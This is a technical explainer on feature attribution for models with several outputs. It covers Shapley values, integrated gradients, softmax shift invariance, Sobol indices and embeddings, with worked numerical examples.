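# Feature attribution for models with several outputs: independent values and softmax probabilities

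## What does a feature attribution explain when a model has several outputs?

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. They give each feature of an input (a pixel, a word, a blood test result) a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. For images, researchers usually show these numbers as a heatmap, with red for features that raised the output and blue for those that lowered it. Developers use attributions to debug networks, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis.

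Most attribution methods apply to a function that returns a single number, but many models return several. A weather model may predict wind speed and wind direction together, and an image classifier returns a probability for each class. Explaining such a model requires choosing which output, or which combination of outputs, to attribute to the features. This choice is fairly easy if the outputs can vary freely, but harder if they are probabilities that must sum to one, because a feature can then change one class's probability just by changing another class's score.

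### Attribution, baseline, completeness and linearity

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a model F that returns one number. Given an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a second input x′, called the baseline, an attribution of F(x) relative to x′ is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x).

The baseline stands for the absence of the features. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. A network has no built-in way to represent a missing pixel, so the user has to choose a baseline, such as a black image, a vector of zeros in place of a word, the average of the training data, or a set of background inputs to average over. The base output is the model's output at the baseline, or its average output over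 the background inputs.

Changing the baseline changes the attribution, even for a very small model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the function x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where it equals 1. Each feature gets a credit of 1/2 relative to the baseline (0, 0), because changing either one alone leaves the product at 0. The first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1 relative to the baseline (1, 0), because only the second has changed. Both attributions are correct, since each explains the change from a different baseline. Choosing a suitable baseline for a classifier is a separate and difficult problem.

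Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the output minus the base output:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is also called summation to delta, local accuracy and, in game theory, efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a check that the attribution has left nothing out. It matters most when people use the output as a quantity, as with a model that sets insurance premiums, and less when they only want the top label.

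An attribution method satisfies linearity if its attributions for a weighted sum of two functions, a × f₁ + b × f₂, are the same weighted sum of its attributions for f₁ and f₂. With such a method, anyone who has the attributions for two outputs of a model can subtract one set from the other to get the attributions for the difference between the outputs, without running the method again. Linearity does not provide a similar shortcut for products, quotients or exponentials.

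### The gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value

The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed:

∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

A large gradient means that a small change to the feature would change the output a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced this method for image classifiers, taking the gradient of one class's score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents it as the gradient of the predicted class's score.

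A gradient needs no baseline, but it is a slope and not a share of the output, so it does not in general satisfy completeness. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, whatever the sums. But if the investor put 100 into the first investment and 1 into the second, 105 of the final capital would come from the first and only 10 from the second. Ancona and colleagues call the slope a local attribution and the share a global one.

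The gradient can also be zero for a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 after that. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although x is the only feature and accounts for the whole change in f between x = 0 and x = 2.

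Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The method averages the gradient along the whole path, so it still counts earlier changes in the output when the gradient is 0 at the end. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, exactly the change in the output. Completeness holds in general, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, typically 20 to 300. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the reference page for the method in a PyTorch library, lists a default of 50 steps and an option to measure the error as the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output.

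The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to evaluate in advance a player's prospects in a game with several players, as Hart (2008) recounts in *Shapley Value*. For attribution, the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, minus the base output. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

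where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Put in words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. The first bracket in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Completeness holds here too, because within any one order the successive changes add up to the total change.

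For the Shapley value, a user must also decide what the model returns when a feature is absent. One common method replaces the absent feature with values from the baseline or the background inputs. Another averages the output over the inputs that are likely given the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods generally agree only when the features are statistically independent. An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features, which is seldom feasible beyond about 20 features, though fast exact algorithms exist for models built from decision trees. For other models, programs estimate the value from a sample of the orders in which features can be added.

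Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness and linearity but can give different attributions. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients for deep networks, mainly because they require less computation, but acknowledge that the choice between the two results is somewhat subjective.

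### One column for each output

All these formulas contain a function F with one output. For a model with m outputs, the usual procedure is to treat each output as a separate function and apply the formula to each. In Ancona and colleagues' definition, the user chooses a target output c, and the method returns each feature's contribution to that output alone. Repeating this for every output gives a table with n rows, one per feature, and m columns, one per output. Completeness then holds for each column separately, with its own base output.

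These tables grow quickly as features and outputs are added. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, 2026) trained a model on 15,931 samples to predict age, sex and a metabolic risk score from 75 blood and clinical measurements. A full explanation of its predictions for one person has 225 entries, three for each measurement. For an image classifier with a thousand classes, the table for each picture has a thousand columns.

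Some software returns the whole table. SHAP, a Python library for computing Shapley values, returns an array indexed by sample, feature and output, with a separate base output for each column. Most other tools require the user to choose a column first. Captum's *FAQ* explains that each method measures how important the inputs are to one particular output value, which the user selects by passing a "target". With three classes, the target is 0, 1 or 2, and it can differ between examples. To explain the sum of several outputs, the user has to wrap the model in a function that computes the sum. If the method satisfies linearity, adding up the columns gives the same result.

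Xplique, a similar library for TensorFlow, takes the target as a list of numbers. For a classifier of dogs, cats and fish, DEEL's *API* guide uses [0, 0, 1] to ask why the model classified a picture as a fish. Replacing the 1 with −1 shows what went against that output. The guide warns that an explanation may make no sense if the user asks about a class the model did not predict.

### Independent values, separate probabilities and softmax probabilities

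How much a reader can learn from one column depends on how the outputs are related. *Multiclass and multioutput algorithms*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, has a simple example of each main case.

A model that predicts wind speed and wind direction returns independent real values. "Independent" here means that no rule determines one output from the others. For instance, a wind of any speed can blow from any direction. Independent outputs can still be correlated in the data or computed by shared parts of the model. Biccari's group, for example, chose its three outputs because they are biologically related.

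A model that tags documents by topic returns a separate yes/no probability for each tag, because a text may be about religion, politics, finance or education, several of these, or none. Such a model normally computes a score for each tag and passes each score through a separate sigmoid, a function that maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The probabilities do not constrain one another. According to the scikit-learn documentation, two labels can both have a 90% probability of applying to the same sample.

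A model that sorts pictures of fruit into oranges, apples and pears is different, because every picture belongs to exactly one class. Its probabilities must sum to one, and the usual way to ensure this is softmax. The model first computes a logit for each class, an unbounded score that may be negative. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. With oⱼ for the logit of class j and pⱼ for its probability:

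pⱼ = exp(oⱼ) / [exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(oₘ)]

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* works through an example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Each probability is one exponential divided by the sum of all three, so every logit affects every probability. If a feature of the picture raises only the dog logit, from 0.3 to 1.3, the probability of chicken falls from 0.69 to 0.59, even though the chicken logit has not changed. Adding the same amount to all three logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

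For a classifier of this kind, each column can therefore hold attributions for either the logit or the probability, and practice varies. Captum's example code attributes a class probability, while the Xplique guide recommends using the layer before softmax. Sarpong and Commey use the logit in their notation, and the first item on their checklist for published studies is to state which number was attributed. The two choices can lead to opposite interpretations, even for a model simple enough to work out by hand.

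### A classifier with three features and three classes

Take a classifier with three classes and three features, A, B and C, each of which is either present or absent. An absent feature adds nothing to the logits. A present one adds the following amounts:

| Feature | Class 1 logit | Class 2 logit | Class 3 logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The input to explain has all three features, and the baseline has none. The logits are (0, 0, 0) at the baseline and (4, 5, 3) at the input. Because the features' effects on the logits add up, the gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the logit attributions in this table (for the two gradient methods, we write a present feature as 1 and an absent one as 0). Each column sums to the change in its logit, as completeness requires: 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 for class 1, 5 for class 2 and 3 for class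 3.

Softmax turns the logits into these probabilities:

| Features present | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| A and C | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The table omits B because adding it to any row raises all three logits by 3, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The last row therefore also describes the full input, for which the model predicts class 2.

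A user who wants to know why the model chose class 2 would naturally look at the class 2 column of the logit table, which assigns 3 to B and 1 each to A and C. B has no effect on any probability, but this column makes it look like the main reason for the prediction. The column also makes A and C look equally helpful, although C alone doubles the probability of class 2, from 0.333 to 0.665, while A alone cuts it to 0.245. If C is already present, adding A leaves class 2 unchanged at 0.665 and only moves probability from class 3 to class 1. A therefore raises the logit of class 2 by 1 but never raises its probability, so it is unclear whether A is evidence for class 2 or against it.

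## How should attributions be made when the outputs are independent real values?

When the outputs are independent real values, a feature's effect on one output can be worked out without looking at the others, so the usual procedure, with one column of attributions per output, is sound. The ambiguity about feature A does not arise, because it comes from softmax, which makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes. Biccari and colleagues proved that computing Shapley values separately for each output is the only procedure that keeps the four properties that define the Shapley value.

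### The component-wise theorem

The four properties, or axioms, are completeness, linearity (also called additivity) and two more:

- Symmetry: two features get the same attribution if adding either one to any set of other features has the same effect.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

Shapley showed that only one rule satisfies all four axioms for a single output. The new theorem keeps the axioms but lets v(S), the change in output when only the features in S are present, be a vector with one entry per output, so a feature's attribution is a vector too. The only rule that satisfies the axioms is still the ordinary Shapley value, applied to each output separately. This excludes rules that mix outputs, such as one that lets a feature's effect on predicted age influence its attribution for a risk score.

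The proof starts with simple games called unanimity games. Each has a fixed group T of features and sets one output to 1 if all the features in T are present, and to 0 otherwise. The other outputs are always 0. Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and two outputs, age and risk score. One unanimity game sets age to 1 when A and B are both present.

1. C never changes anything, so by the dummy axiom it gets (0, 0).
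2. A and B are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get the same vector, (s, t).
3. By completeness, the attributions add up to (1, 0). Hence 2s = 1 and 2t = 0, and A and B each get (1/2, 0).

The same steps work for any group T of features and any output. Each feature in T gets 1/|T| of the game's one nonzero output, and zero for every other output.

Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. To find the weights for output k, start with single features and work up to larger groups, subtracting at each stage what the smaller groups already explain:

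wₖ(T) = vₖ(T) − Σ wₖ(R), summed over all non-empty groups R that are smaller than T and contained in it

Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, call this weight the synergy of the group. By linearity, the attribution of output k to feature i is

φᵢₖ = Σ wₖ(T) / |T|, summed over all groups T that contain i

This formula contains only weights for output k and is the ordinary Shapley value for that output. In the earlier example of x₁ × x₂, each feature alone has a synergy of 0 and the pair has a synergy of 1, so each feature gets 1/2.

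Much of the conclusion depends on requiring completeness in every column. If completeness applied only to the total over all outputs, one could compute the ordinary Shapley values, average each feature's values over the outputs and write that average in every column. This rule satisfies symmetry, dummy and linearity, and its grand total is correct, but it makes each output's attributions depend equally on all the outputs.

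The result also has close precursors. Forré and Jansma treat vector payoffs in a more general setting, where some groups of players may be unable to form. Their linearity axiom separates the outputs by allowing the weights in a sum to be vectors, whereas Biccari and colleagues assume only numerical weights and derive the separation. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) introduces a method for attributing whole probability vectors and includes a similar uniqueness proof with vector-valued unanimity games.

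### Joint methods that give up an axiom

Biccari and colleagues describe the theorem as conditional: a method can still explain the outputs jointly if it drops one of the axioms, for example by requiring completeness only for a weighted total of the outputs.

One method that couples the outputs is Shapley Chains (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023), designed for classifier chains, which predict the outputs one after another and use each prediction as an extra input for the next. In their example, a model predicts whether a patient has obesity, then uses that prediction, along with genetics, environment, physical activity and eating habits, to predict psoriasis. The method computes Shapley values for each classifier in the chain. It then divides the credit that the obesity prediction received for psoriasis among the original features, in proportion to the absolute size of their attributions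 for obesity. If the obesity prediction has a credit of 0.2 and physical activity accounts for half of the absolute attributions for obesity, activity receives 0.1. These proportions are ratios of absolute values, so the method loses linearity. It also loses the direction of each feature's effect on obesity, although Ayad and colleagues note that signed values could replace the absolute ones.

The Shapley Chains paper tests its method on a toy problem with two binary features and three outputs: *and*, *or* and *xor* (exactly one of the two is true). With separate logistic regressions, SHAP gave both features zero credit for *xor*. With a chain that predicted *and* and *or* first, Shapley Chains gave both features indirect credit. But a logistic regression cannot learn *xor* from the two features alone, so zero was a fair description of the separate model, and the chain is a different and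 better model. If the whole chain is treated as one function from the two features to *xor*, the ordinary Shapley value also gives both features credit, without any coupling of outputs. The results also depended on the order of the chain, and the features again got no credit when *xor* came first.

### Joint and separate models in practice

Biccari's group also compared its joint model of age, sex and metabolic risk (a score called MetSCORE) with three separate models trained on the same data. Before training, the group dropped some measurements that were highly correlated with others. The joint model was a neural network whose three outputs shared a set of internal features, and each separate model had the same design but only one output. The group computed the attributions with SHAP's approximation for neural networks, using 100 background samples.

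| Output | Accuracy, joint model | Accuracy, separate model | Cosine similarity of importances | Rank correlation of importances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² 0.621 | R² 0.653 | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | R² 0.812 | R² 0.817 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 94.9% correct | 95.0% correct | 0.974 | 0.864 |

Training the joint model took 89 seconds, compared with 249 seconds in total for the three separate models. These times don't include computing the explanations, which can also take less work with a joint model because each evaluation returns all the outputs.

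The last two columns compare the overall importance of the features, so explanations for individual people may agree less well. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the few largest importances, and the rank correlations are lower. Biccari and colleagues explain the agreement by proving that if two models' outputs never differ by more than some amount, their exact Shapley values differ by at most twice that amount. This bound is loose, because if two models' age predictions differed by up to three years, one feature's attributions could still differ by six. The experiment is therefore evidence that joint training did little to change the explanations on this dataset, rather than a test of the theorem, which holds for any model.

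### Attributions follow linear changes of the outputs

Suppose a user has attributions for a model f with several outputs and wants them for new quantities computed from those outputs, such as a sum, a difference or a value in other units. If the new outputs are Mf, where M is a fixed matrix, their attributions are M times the old ones. For the Shapley value, M simply moves outside the sum:

φᵢ(Mf) = Σ weight(S) × [M v(S ∪ {i}) − M v(S)] = M φᵢ(f)

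Integrated gradients follow the same rule, because the gradient of Mf is M times the gradient of f. Adding a constant to an output doesn't change its attributions, since the base output shifts by the same amount. The rule requires the same baseline for every output. When a program estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features, the rule holds exactly only if the program uses the same orders for every output.

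As an example, take a model that predicts a day's high and low temperatures in °C from cloud cover (in tenths of the sky), wind speed (in km/h) and yesterday's average temperature:

high = 11.5 − 0.5 × cloud − 0.1 × wind + 0.8 × yesterday

low = −5.5 + 0.5 × cloud + 0.1 × wind + 0.8 × yesterday

In this model, clouds and wind make days cooler and nights warmer. The baseline is an average day, with cloud cover of 5, wind of 10 and a temperature of 15 °C the day before, for which the model predicts a high of 20 and a low of 10. On the day to explain, cloud cover is 9, wind is 20 and the previous day's temperature was 20 °C, and the model predicts a high of 21 and a low of 17. Biccari and colleagues show that, for a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Cloud cover therefore contributes −0.5 ×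 (9 − 5) = −2 to the high.

| Feature | High (°C) | Low (°C) | High (°F) | High minus low (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover | −2 | +2 | −3.6 | −4 |
| Wind speed | −1 | +1 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Yesterday's temperature | +4 | +4 | +7.2 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | +7 | +1.8 | −6 |

The last two columns can be computed from the first two without running the method again. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies each attribution by 1.8, and the constant 32 has no effect. The attributions for the difference between high and low are the first column minus the second. Completeness still holds, because these attributions sum to −6 °C, and the difference falls from 10 °C on an average day to 4 °C on this one.

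Yesterday's temperature is the most important feature for both the high and the low, yet it has no effect on the difference between them. The same thing happens in medicine, where a model may predict a patient's outcomes with and without a treatment, and the difference is the treatment's effect. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) notes that feature importances for the effect generally differ from those for either outcome. Some variables influence both outcomes similarly, while others, such as hormone receptor status in cancer patients, determine who responds to treatment. A doctor who looked only at the attributions for each outcome could easily pick the wrong variables for predicting the treatment's effect.

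### Norms and other nonlinear summaries

The rule fails for norms (the lengths of vectors) and maxima because they are not linear. Consider a model that predicts the wind as an eastward and a northward speed in metres per second. It predicts no wind at the baseline. Feature A adds (3, 0) and feature B adds (−3, 4), so the prediction is (0, 4), a wind speed of 4 metres per second.

The attribution vectors of A and B have lengths 3 and 5. These add up to 8, twice the predicted speed, because the two eastward effects cancel. Attributing the speed itself requires computing it for each set of features, which gives 3 with A alone, 5 with B alone and 4 with both. A adds 3 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. B adds 5 or 1, so its Shapley value is 3. These values add up to the predicted speed of 4. In general, the Shapley values of the speed can't be found from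 the two attribution vectors alone, so the user has to run the attribution method again on the speed.

Averaging absolute attributions over a dataset causes the same problem. A feature's average absolute attributions for the high and the low do not determine its average absolute attribution for the difference between them. Anyone who may later need attributions for other combinations of the outputs should therefore store the signed attributions for each example.

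### Ranking features over all outputs

People often want a single ranking of features for the whole model. The simplest way to get one is to add up each feature's absolute attributions over the outputs, but that ranking depends on the outputs' units. In the biomedical experiment, the joint model's average error was 6.3 years for age and 0.076 for MetSCORE. Attributions on such different scales cannot sensibly be added, because the age attributions would determine almost the entire ranking. Dividing each output's attributions by that output's standard deviation before adding them removes this problem.

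Sobol indices are another way to rank features. They measure how much each input contributes to an output's variance over the whole range of inputs, so they do not explain any single prediction. The index of an input is the variance of the average output given that input, divided by the output's total variance. For several outputs, Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, add up the numerators over all outputs and divide by the sum of the total variances. The result is the average of the separate Sobol indices, weighted by each output's variance.

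The result does not change if one rotates the output vector or multiplies every output by the same number. Gamboa and colleagues prove that no other fixed weighting of the outputs is unaffected by all rotations and reflections. Their argument is short: if two outputs had different weights, swapping them would change the index. But other linear changes can still alter the ranking. In the temperature model, suppose that the inputs are independent, with standard deviations of 3 for cloud cover, 5 for wind and 5 for yesterday's temperature. The indices are then as follows:

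| Feature | Summed variances, high and low | Summed variances, high and difference | Adjusted for covariance, either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover | 12% | 39% | 45% |
| Wind speed | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Yesterday's temperature | 86% | 56% | 50% |

The first two columns describe the same model, since the high and the low determine the difference. The last column uses the index Tr(Σ⁻¹C)/k from *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2013), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the k outputs, C is the part of it due to one input, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Using this index is equivalent to converting the outputs into uncorrelated quantities with equal variance and averaging their Sobol indices. In this example, the quantities are the day's average temperature, which depends only on yesterday's, and the difference between high and low, which gets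 90% of its variance from cloud cover.

This index is the same for any invertible linear change of the outputs, including a change of units, but it gives a combination of outputs that hardly varies as much weight as one that varies a lot. The summed variances are better when the outputs share a unit and large changes matter more. They are still used, for example in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Spatial Sets* (2026), which applies them to outputs that are regions of space by integrating the variance over all locations. *Sobol' Matrices For Multi-Output Models With Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) states that no extension to several outputs is generally accepted, and proposes dividing up the covariances between outputs as well as their variances.

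Gamboa and colleagues assume independent inputs. For correlated inputs, one can use Shapley effects, which treat the variance explained by each group of inputs as the payoff of a game. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes their advantages and limits. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to one, so they are easy to read as percentages. But they cannot separate interactions between inputs from correlations, and an input with no effect on the output may still get a positive share.

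### Separate yes/no probabilities

The component-wise approach also suits a model that tags documents, since its probabilities do not constrain one another. A feature that raises only the score for "politics" cannot lower the probability of "finance". Because the sigmoid is an increasing function, a feature that raises a tag's score whatever other features are present also has a positive Shapley value for the tag's probability, although the value's size relative to those of other features may change.

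The probability that a tag does not apply is one minus the probability that it does, so by the linear rule its attributions are the same numbers with opposite signs. SHAP's output for such models can include both sets. *Feature extraction using Spectral Clustering for Gene Function Prediction* (2022) describes a separate table for each possible gene function, with a positive and a negative column, the second of which adds no information. By the same rule, adding up a feature's attributions over all tags shows how much it changed the expected number of tags, which is the sum of their probabilities.

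When there are many tags, the rare ones often have too little data. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, addresses this with FLEX, which approximates a classifier by a simple linear model for each label. Each label has its own list of features that count for or against it, and a feature can count for several labels. To fit these models, FLEX estimates how the features vary together, using data pooled from all labels. On a set of emails with 53 labels and 1,001 features, the average label had only 64 positive examples. Pooling raised the agreement with the classifier, measured by the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), from 0.814 to 0.994. Pooling helped on four of the five datasets. White measured this agreement on the predictions used for fitting, so it may be lower on new data. FLEX describes a classifier in general and does not attribute individual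 predictions, but it illustrates that outputs can share data for estimation while each keeps its own explanation.

### Embeddings

An embedding is a vector of real values that a model computes to represent an input, such as an image, so that similar inputs get similar vectors. Its coordinates usually have no meaning of their own. Rotating all of a model's embeddings together preserves every distance and angle between them but changes the attributions for each coordinate. A separate explanation of one coordinate, though correct, is therefore of little use.

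Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, attribute a single number instead. They keep the embedding f(x) of the input fixed, and measure how well the embedding of a changed input z matches it by taking the inner product:

g(z) = f₁(x) × f₁(z) + f₂(x) × f₂(z) + … + fₘ(x) × fₘ(z)

The function g is a weighted sum of the outputs, with the coordinates of f(x) as fixed weights. Any attribution method that satisfies linearity can therefore be applied to g in one run, without computing a column for each coordinate. If the method also satisfies completeness, the attributions add up to the squared length of f(x) minus the base value of g. Rotating the embeddings leaves g, and therefore the attributions, unchanged, but stretching a single coordinate changes the attributions.

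If the wind prediction (0, 4) were an embedding, feature A would get 0 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 0 and feature B would get 0 × (−3) + 4 × 4 = 16, the embedding's whole squared length. A gets zero because its effect is at right angles to the final embedding.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on models for handwritten digits, heart recordings and small photographs. Replacing the most important features with baseline values moved the embedding much further than replacing random features did, and integrated gradients worked best for all three models. They also found that the maps for single coordinates were hard to interpret even in networks designed to give each coordinate a separate meaning. Stronger separation did not reliably make these maps more distinct, so combining the coordinates seems to lose little.

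The inner product only shows which features keep an embedding close to where it already is. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that people usually have a more specific question, such as why an image resembles pictures of dogs rather than cats. Their method, COCOA, attributes the average similarity to a chosen set of examples (the corpus) minus the average similarity to a comparison set (the foil). COCOA uses cosine similarity, which is nonlinear because it divides by the embedding's length, so the similarity has to be computed inside the function being explained.

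In one test, Lin and colleagues started from a blurred image, restored the pixels each method ranked most important first, and tracked the probability of the corpus class. Higher scores mean the method found pixels that matter for that class. With integrated gradients, COCOA scored 0.81 on X-rays, against 0.63 for a version of the label-free method that also used cosine similarity. On ImageNet photographs the scores were 0.42 and 0.36, but on the smaller CIFAR-10 images COCOA was slightly behind, at 0.39 against 0.40. The test favours COCOA because its corpus specifies the class being scored, which is also its main advantage for a user who can supply a corpus.

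## What changes when the outputs are probabilities that sum to one?

Unlike with independent outputs, a feature's attributions for softmax probabilities sum to zero over the classes, so a positive attribution for one class requires a negative attribution for at least one other. Also, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this amount may vary from input to input, so the attributions for a single logit can mislead. In the three-class example, such a shared amount made feature B look important and feature A look helpful to class 2.

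### Attributions of probabilities sum to zero over the classes

The proof needs a method that satisfies linearity and gives a constant output zero attribution. The gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all qualify, since a constant has no slope and every feature is a dummy for it. Write φᵢ(pₖ) for the attribution of class k's probability to feature i. Then

φᵢ(p₁) + … + φᵢ(pₘ) = φᵢ(p₁ + … + pₘ) = φᵢ(1) = 0

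The first step follows from linearity, the second from the probabilities summing to one for every input, and the third from the rule for constants.

The Shapley values in the example confirm this. B never changes a probability, so only the order of A and C matters. If A comes first, it raises the probability of class 1 from 0.333 to 0.665, a gain of 0.332. If it comes after C, it raises it from 0.090 to 0.245, a gain of 0.155. The average is 0.243. The same calculation for the other entries gives this table:

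| Feature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.243 | −0.044 | −0.199 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.332 | +0.376 | −0.044 | 0 |
| Total | −0.089 | +0.332 | −0.243 | 0 |

Each column still satisfies completeness. For class 2, the attributions add up to 0.332, which is the rise in its probability from 0.333 to 0.665. The table also shows that A raises the probability of class 1, mostly at the expense of class 3, and slightly lowers that of class 2. C's attribution for class 2 is larger than the whole rise.

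Independent outputs have no such rule. In the temperature model, yesterday's temperature added 4 °C to both the high and the low, but no feature can raise every class probability at once. The rule also makes one column redundant, because the others determine it. If a feature raises the probabilities of two classes and lowers those of two others, the four numbers show how much each probability changed, but not how much moved from one particular class to another.

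Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, call the requirement that a feature's relevance values sum to zero across classes the class zero-sum axiom. They argue that a method that assigns a feature positive relevance for every class does not help anyone understand the model. Their method replaces a word with likely alternatives and measures the average drop in a class's probability. It satisfies the axiom because the probabilities sum to one before and after the replacement.

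Harbecke and Alt also write that no method can satisfy both their axiom and completeness, which they define as the attributions adding up to the prediction itself. Such attributions would total 1 over all features and classes, but their axiom requires 0. There is no conflict if the attributions instead add up to the output minus the base output, because both are probability vectors that sum to one, so their difference sums to zero.

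The rule fails for methods that discard signs, such as taking the absolute value of the gradient or replacing negative values in a heatmap with zero. It also holds only approximately for Shapley values estimated from different samples for each class. A table of probability attributions whose rows do not sum to zero therefore points to one of these causes or to an error.

### Two classes need only one number

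With two classes, the attributions for one class are those for the other with the sign reversed, as with the yes/no tags. The logits also reduce to a single number. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(o₁) gives

p₁ = 1 / [1 + exp(−(o₁ − o₂))]

which is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Many two-class models compute only this difference. Their single logit has no shared amount to add or remove, and it rises exactly when the probability of class 1 rises.

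Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, illustrate this with a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. A single curve shows how age affects the logit. Rewriting the model with two logits gives the same curve at half the height for dying and its mirror image for surviving, and each curve rises where the probability of its outcome rises. This works only because the rewriting splits the curve evenly. A two-class model can also have logits that both rise with age. If the logit for dying rises faster, the curve for surviving rises while the probability of surviving falls.

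With three or more classes, no single difference determines the probabilities, so models have to keep several logits.

### The same probabilities from different logits

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This property is called shift invariance, and the amount need not be a constant. Let g(x) be any function of the input. Adding it to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax formula by exp(g(x)), which cancels:

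exp(oⱼ + g(x)) / Σ exp(oₖ + g(x)) = exp(oⱼ) / Σ exp(oₖ)

The softmax formula gives oⱼ − oₖ = log(pⱼ / pₖ), so the probabilities determine every difference between logits. If two models give the same probabilities for an input, their logits can therefore differ only by an amount that is the same for every class. This amount may vary from one input to another.

By linearity, adding g to every logit adds φᵢ(g) to feature i's attribution for every class. The next table gives the attributions for the class 2 logit in four versions of the example classifier. For any given input, all four return the same probabilities.

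| Amount added to every logit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| −3 if B is present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 if A is present, −3 if B is present | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| +4 if A is present, −5 if C is present | 5 | 3 | −4 |

In the last version, C looks like strong evidence against class 2, although it is the reason the model predicts class 2. Other choices could produce any three numbers in this column. The attributions for a single logit therefore depend on how someone chose to write the model as much as on how it classifies. Differences between columns do not depend on that choice. In every version, A adds 1 more to the logit of class 1 than to that of class 2.

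Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the gradient of a probability depends on the gradients of the logits. For class c and feature x, it can be written as

∂p꜀/∂x = p꜀ × [ ∂o꜀/∂x − Σ pⱼ ∂oⱼ/∂x ]

The sum is the average of the logit gradients over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Increasing a feature raises a class's probability only if the gradient of that class's logit is greater than this average. For B, every logit gradient is 3, so the average is also 3 and the gradient of each probability is 0. For A at the full input, the average is 0.245 × 2 + 0.665 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 = 1.155. The gradient of class 2's probability is therefore 0.665 × (1 − 1.155) = −0.10, although the gradient of its logit is +1.

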